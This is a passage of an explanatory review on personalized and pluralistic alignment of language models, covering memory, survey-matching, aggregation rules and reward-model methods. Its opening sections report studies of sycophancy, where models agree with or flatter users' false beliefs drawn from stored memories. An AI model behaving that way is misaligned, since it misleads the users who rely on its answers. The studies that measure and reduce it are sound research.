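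A developer could therefore ask whether an informed person would need a detail from the profile to answer correctly. They would often need to know about allergies, symptoms or a budget, but usually not the user's opinion of the answer. A model can also mislead by leaving things out. For example, "Rest and drink plenty of water" is short and true, but it might not stop someone from taking antibiotics they already have.

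### Limits that apply to everyone

*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, 2023) proposes three layers of rules. Governments would set restrictions that nobody can change, companies would add their own requirements, and users could adapt the model within those limits. A user could ask for blunt or religious answers, for example, but not for help with a serious crime.

Someone must choose the limits on adaptation, and the people choosing may have narrow or self-interested views. Even the experiments on sycophancy depend on such choices. Jain and colleagues relied on a Reddit forum's verdicts, and Bensal and colleagues used moral questions on which crowdworkers largely agreed. Limits are easy to defend when evidence can settle the question, as with false claims about antibiotics, but much harder to justify when people's values conflict.

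Large developers already limit how far their models adapt to users. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to change their stance just to agree with a user. It also says the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise tells the model to avoid sycophancy and to state clear evidence plainly even when it is unwelcome. Users can ask Claude for harsh feedback or crude language, but they can't remove a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons.

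### Controlling what the model remembers

By late 2025, ChatGPT users could view and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or start a temporary chat without it. They could also choose a personality for ChatGPT or write standing instructions about style. Claude users could edit their memory summary, start incognito chats and choose a writing style.

These controls help with privacy and with mistakes that users notice. They do less to reduce sycophancy, because someone with a false belief has no reason to delete a note that records it. Developers therefore have to address sycophancy by changing how the system stores and uses memories. Bensal and colleagues reduced it by storing the assistant's side of the conversation too, or by replacing separate notes with a summary of the whole exchange.

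Showing the model fewer memories also reduces sycophancy and leakage, but it makes the model worse at tasks that need a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered out memories whose wording wasn't similar enough to the question. With the strictest filter, the average failure rate fell from 88% to 14% for sycophancy and from 50% to zero for leakage, but it rose from 20% to 97% on tests that required a helpful memory.

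A more selective instruction, which told models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs or preferences as facts, gave a better balance. It came from an automated search that used examples of the models' failures, and it outperformed an instruction that a language model wrote from the grading criteria alone.

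## What should a model do when its users hold different values?

Personalization doesn't settle how a model should handle disagreement between its users. Suppose a city is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, and residents ask a chatbot about the plan. A perfectly personalized chatbot could give the case for the plan to people who already like it, and the case against it to people who drive to work. Both groups might be happy with their answers, but neither would learn why the other disagrees. The city also couldn't send these answers to every household as a single leaflet, or use them to estimate how many residents support the plan.

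Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve or represent people with differing values instead of fitting it to a single averaged preference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as one form of it, because a personalized model adopts the values of a particular user. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate but related problem. They point out that a model can predict each user's preferences without covering the range of views in a population, and can match a population's views without giving any particular user a suitable answer.

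### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three goals for a pluralistic model. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question about car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of people want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Goal | What the model does | What a test should check |
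|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all three positions | Whether it covers the positions that people support |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues from a requested priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer follows that priority faithfully |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Whether the shares match those in the population |

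Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers can add restrictions, for example on safety. Deciding where the window ends is difficult, because a window that is too wide gives a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the language models of the time struggled to do this.

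With steerable pluralism, someone has to decide which perspectives a user may request. Broad labels such as "older residents" also encourage stereotyping. Even a suitable answer doesn't prove that the model applied the requested values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studies decisions made for organizations. In one field, it found that models' outputs were similarly accurate, but their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched the organization's. In the streets example, a model might recommend exemptions because they help delivery companies, even though the user asked it to put people with limited mobility first.

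Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey or testing its questions before asking real people. It is less suitable for advice. A resident who asked once would get one position at random, with a 20% chance of a recommendation to keep current access, whatever their circumstances. Unless the developer excludes harmful opinions, a model that matches the population will also repeat them as often as people express them.

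### Methods for each goal

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can pursue all three goals. It connects a large model to six smaller ones, which the researchers trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the large model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one answer.
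- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The researchers compared this system with simpler methods, such as telling the large model to reflect diverse values. To test Overton pluralism, they used a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations, and checked how many of these values appeared in the answers. The system improved on the best alternative by 28% with Llama 2 and 50% with ChatGPT, the two main models.

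For steerable pluralism, a model had to pick the most common survey answer among a named group, such as the supporters of a political party. The system was 50.8% accurate with Llama 2, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative, and 56.4% accurate with ChatGPT, compared with 53.1%. On moral dilemmas, its probabilities were on average 16% closer to the target distribution than the best alternative's. However, for ambiguous dilemmas, the researchers assumed an even split as the target rather than measuring it in a survey.

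The system can only represent communities for which it has a model. Wu and Bodhwani note that no choice of weights can restore a missing view. With equal weights, splitting one community into two would also increase its influence, even if nobody's opinion changed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, so it doesn't need separate models.

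To achieve distributional pluralism, a developer can also train a model directly on survey results. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked what priority the U.S. government should give to increasing education spending. Among respondents, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done.

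Training only on the most popular answer would push its probability toward 100%. Jo instead minimizes

$$-\sum_v P(v \mid x)\,\log Q(v \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of respondents who gave answer $v$ to question $x$, and $Q$ is the probability that the model gives it. This loss is lowest when the two match, so the ideal model would call education spending a top priority 53.8% of the time.

Jo measured the remaining mismatch by how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far along the scale. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after. Jo compared this with temperature scaling, which makes a model's probabilities more or less even without retraining it. One setting for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. A separate setting for each question reduced it to 0.11, slightly better than training, but choosing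 those settings requires the survey results that the model is supposed to predict.

Training on one topic usually helped with others. For example, training on questions about politics improved the model's match on questions about trust in institutions. But the survey training made the model less accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its general knowledge scores improved, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and left the punchlines out of its jokes. These results come from one very small model, so larger models may react differently.

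### Whose preferences define success

Anyone who claims that a model represents people's views has to specify which people. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 named both a pluralistic goal and a group of real people whose judgments could serve as the standard. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination of goal and group, so the table has 38 entries.

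| Goal | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of these papers tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. To fill this gap, Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which positions each group finds defensible. The count of zero for steerable pluralism is less informative because it depends more on how they classified the papers. They also caution that the counts describe their own collection, not the whole field.

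The choice of group matters because a model can match a population perfectly while misrepresenting everyone in it. Suppose half the city's residents live in the center, where 80% support more car-free streets, and half live in the suburbs, where 20% do. A model reverses the two figures. Its estimate for the whole city is still correct:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)$$

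But within each group, the model is wrong by 60 percentage points. If the city used the model to find out what suburban residents thought, it would predict strong support for a plan that most of them oppose. Wu and Bodhwani constructed this example to show that the error is possible, not that existing models make it.

A model can also have a small overall error and still miss an opinion entirely. If a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, it misplaces only 10 percentage points but never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

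Tests of the other two goals have similar weaknesses. A model can appear to cover more views by inventing some, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Here $H$ is the set of positions that people support and $M$ is the set that the model presents. If people support three positions on car-free streets, and the model presents two of them along with two that nobody holds, its coverage is 67% and its validity is 50%.

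A steerable model can likewise respond to a request without following it faithfully. Suppose 45% of older residents support the expansion, and the model's default estimate is 50%. When asked to answer for older residents, the model lowers its estimate to 20%. The request moves the estimate by 30 points but increases the error from 5 points to 25.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

Sometimes a developer doesn't know who the user is, or needs a single answer for everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared model may also be better when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. In each of these cases, the developer needs a rule for combining different groups' scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that training losses already contain such rules, even if nobody chose them. Ordinary RLHF, for example, ranks answers by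 their Borda count.

Suppose the city wants one recommendation about its streets. Half its residents live without a car, and the other half depend on one. In the table, a group's regret is how much lower it scores a recommendation than its favorite.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents without a car | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Residents who depend on a car | 0 | 2 | 6 |
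| Average score | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Lowest group score | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest group regret | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Each rule leads to a different recommendation. Maximizing the average score favors broad expansion. A max-min rule, which maximizes the worst-off group's score, favors keeping current access. Minimizing the largest regret favors expansion with exemptions, because it leaves neither group more than 4 points below its favorite option.

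Shirali and colleagues argue that preference data can support only rules based on a weighted average. Labels don't show where a group's scale starts, so adding 4 to every score from residents who depend on a car leaves their predicted choices unchanged. Each option's average score rises by 2, so the ranking by average stays the same. But the lowest score from any group becomes 4 for broad expansion, 6 for exemptions and 3 for current access. The max-min rule now selects exemptions, although nobody's preferences have changed.

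Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of groups' scores ranks answers the same way for every set of scores consistent with the data. This rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores together. They recommend weighting everyone equally because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

The argument for max-min is that maximizing the average can sacrifice one group to benefit another. Broad expansion has the best average in the table even though it gives car-dependent residents their worst outcome. If they made up only 10% of the city, their losses would count for even less in the average. Chidambaram and colleagues describe an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, that addresses this by training a model to maximize the lowest group reward.

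A developer could make max-min well defined by choosing a common starting point, such as setting each group's score for current access to zero. But each group could then veto any change that made it worse off, because its score would fall below zero. The labels can't show whether this would be fair.

Regret doesn't depend on where a group's scores start. Adding 4 to all of a group's scores also adds 4 to the score of its favorite, so the difference stays the same. The theorem doesn't rule out this method, because it covers only rules that evaluate an answer by the groups' scores for that answer, and regret also depends on each group's score for its favorite.

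The drawback is that adding an option can change the recommendation even when the new option isn't the one recommended. Suppose the city also considers adding parking, which scores 10 with car-dependent residents and 0 with the others. The largest regrets become 10 for broad expansion, 8 for exemptions, 7 for current access and 10 for parking, so the recommendation switches from exemptions to current access.

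All three rules also assume that a one-point difference in score matters equally to both groups. But a group's choices may imply large score gaps because its members are more decisive, not because they care more about the outcome.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply the regret rule to language models with a method called min-max regret aggregation (MMRA). It uses the user types found by EM-DPO and compares the shared model with one trained for each type. MMRA starts with equal weights for all types and repeats three steps:

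1. Train the shared model briefly with DPO, giving more weight to labels from annotators who probably belong to heavily weighted types.
2. Estimate each type's regret under the shared model.
3. Set each type's new weight in proportion to $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its regret and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond.

If two types have regrets of 4 and 1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, their weights in the next round are 82% and 18%. The table shows the largest regret of any type in tests with simulated users.

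| Method | National opinions | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| MMRA | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the types' models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Chidambaram and colleagues say that MMRA almost halves regret, which is true in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, against ordinary DPO on the personality data, regret was only 17% lower. The results also depend on EM-DPO finding the right groups. MMRA can't protect a group that EM-DPO has merged with another, and the problem wouldn't show up in the regret figures.

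### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also preserve disagreement by training several reward models instead of combining everyone's preferences into one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight, $\alpha_j$. For any two answers, the share of the weight that favors the first is

$$\hat p = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big]$$

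where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if reward model $j$ scores the first answer higher and 0 otherwise. The reward models are pairwise calibrated if this share matches the annotators' split on every pair. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, for example, reward models with 70% of the weight should prefer it too. A single reward model has to put all its weight on one side, so it would be off by at least 30 percentage points.

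The method learns from how annotators split on each pair and doesn't need to know who they are. Nor does it need a reward model for every person. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number required depends on the desired accuracy rather than the size of the population. The reason resembles the logic of an opinion poll. If $k$ people are drawn at random from a population in which a share $p$ prefers the first answer, the expected squared error is

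$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

With 25 people, this is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

Finding the right reward models is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for one prompt with every vote share known. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time and trains each on the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting sets matched annotators' splits more closely than the best possible single reward model.

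Matching the votes still doesn't reveal which views people hold. Suppose residents split 50/50 on every pair of street plans. Two different sets of reward models, each with two equally weighted members, would match these votes perfectly:

| | Half the weight | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | Broad expansion, exemptions, current access | Current access, exemptions, broad expansion |
| Set B | Exemptions, broad expansion, current access | Current access, broad expansion, exemptions |

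Each cell ranks the plans from best to worst. Nobody ranks exemptions first in set A, but half the population does in set B. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to find a mix that fits the votes. They also assume that each annotator has fixed preferences, so if annotators are actually wavering, the reward models will represent groups that don't exist.

A calibrated set of reward models might also include one with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy a developer can lose by removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, but the limit is loose. Suppose the typical error is 10 percentage points, and the developer removes every reward model whose disagreement rate is more than 40 points above three times the lowest achievable rate. The theorem then guarantees only that the typical error will stay at or below 60 points.

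The developer can train a separate language model on each reward model and use the resulting language models for any of the three pluralistic goals. Showing all their answers gives users a range of views, selecting the model that best matches a user's stated preference makes the system steerable, and choosing a model at random according to the weights reproduces the mix of opinions. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of models small, partly to avoid the echo chambers that extreme personalization could create.

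### Are preferences good evidence of values?

All these methods treat people's preferences as the standard a model should meet. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong standard. They say people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences can change with the situation. For example, a resident might support car-free streets because they want cleaner air, then oppose them after learning that a disabled neighbor would lose access. The resident may have valued both clean air and access all along, even though their preference changed.

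A single score also assumes that people can always weigh one value against another. Someone comparing a plan for a public space that offers cleaner air with one that offers easier access may be unable to say which is better, without considering them equally good. If they did consider them equally good, adding a bench to either plan should make them prefer it, and it usually wouldn't. *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of people's preferences about the design of public spaces, may contain examples of this. Roughly half of its comparisons remained neutral, which *LIVS* attributes to persistent tensions between the participants' values, though some of these answers may just reflect indifference.

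Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating every judgment as an overall preference. An annotator who marks an answer as less harmful hasn't necessarily said they would rather receive it. Adding up such judgments may therefore fail to measure people's welfare, or what they would consider morally acceptable.

They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A city's public information assistant might have to report traffic figures accurately and explain how each plan would affect different residents. A writing tool for a campaign group could argue for one side. Different systems would follow different standards, so no single model would have to satisfy everyone's combined preferences.

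Defenders of preference data could reply that imperfect evidence is still useful. Developers can check a reward model's predictions against new choices more easily than they can test whether a model is "a good assistant". Some stated preferences also last. Most PRISM-X participants still endorsed the instructions they had written two years earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learning from rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. Choosing the clearer of two summaries is probably such a task, but choosing a street plan may not be.

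A stronger reply is that negotiating standards brings back the original disagreement. Residents who want different street plans may also disagree about what a fair assistant should say, and someone has to decide whose views count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the aim should be to find standards people can accept despite their different interests, rather than the standard with the highest total score. This can work when people agree on a procedure but not on the outcome. Supporters and opponents of car-free streets might both accept an assistant that presents each side's best arguments, even if each would prefer one that took their side. But they may still disagree about which arguments are reasonable enough to include, and the developer would then need another way to decide.
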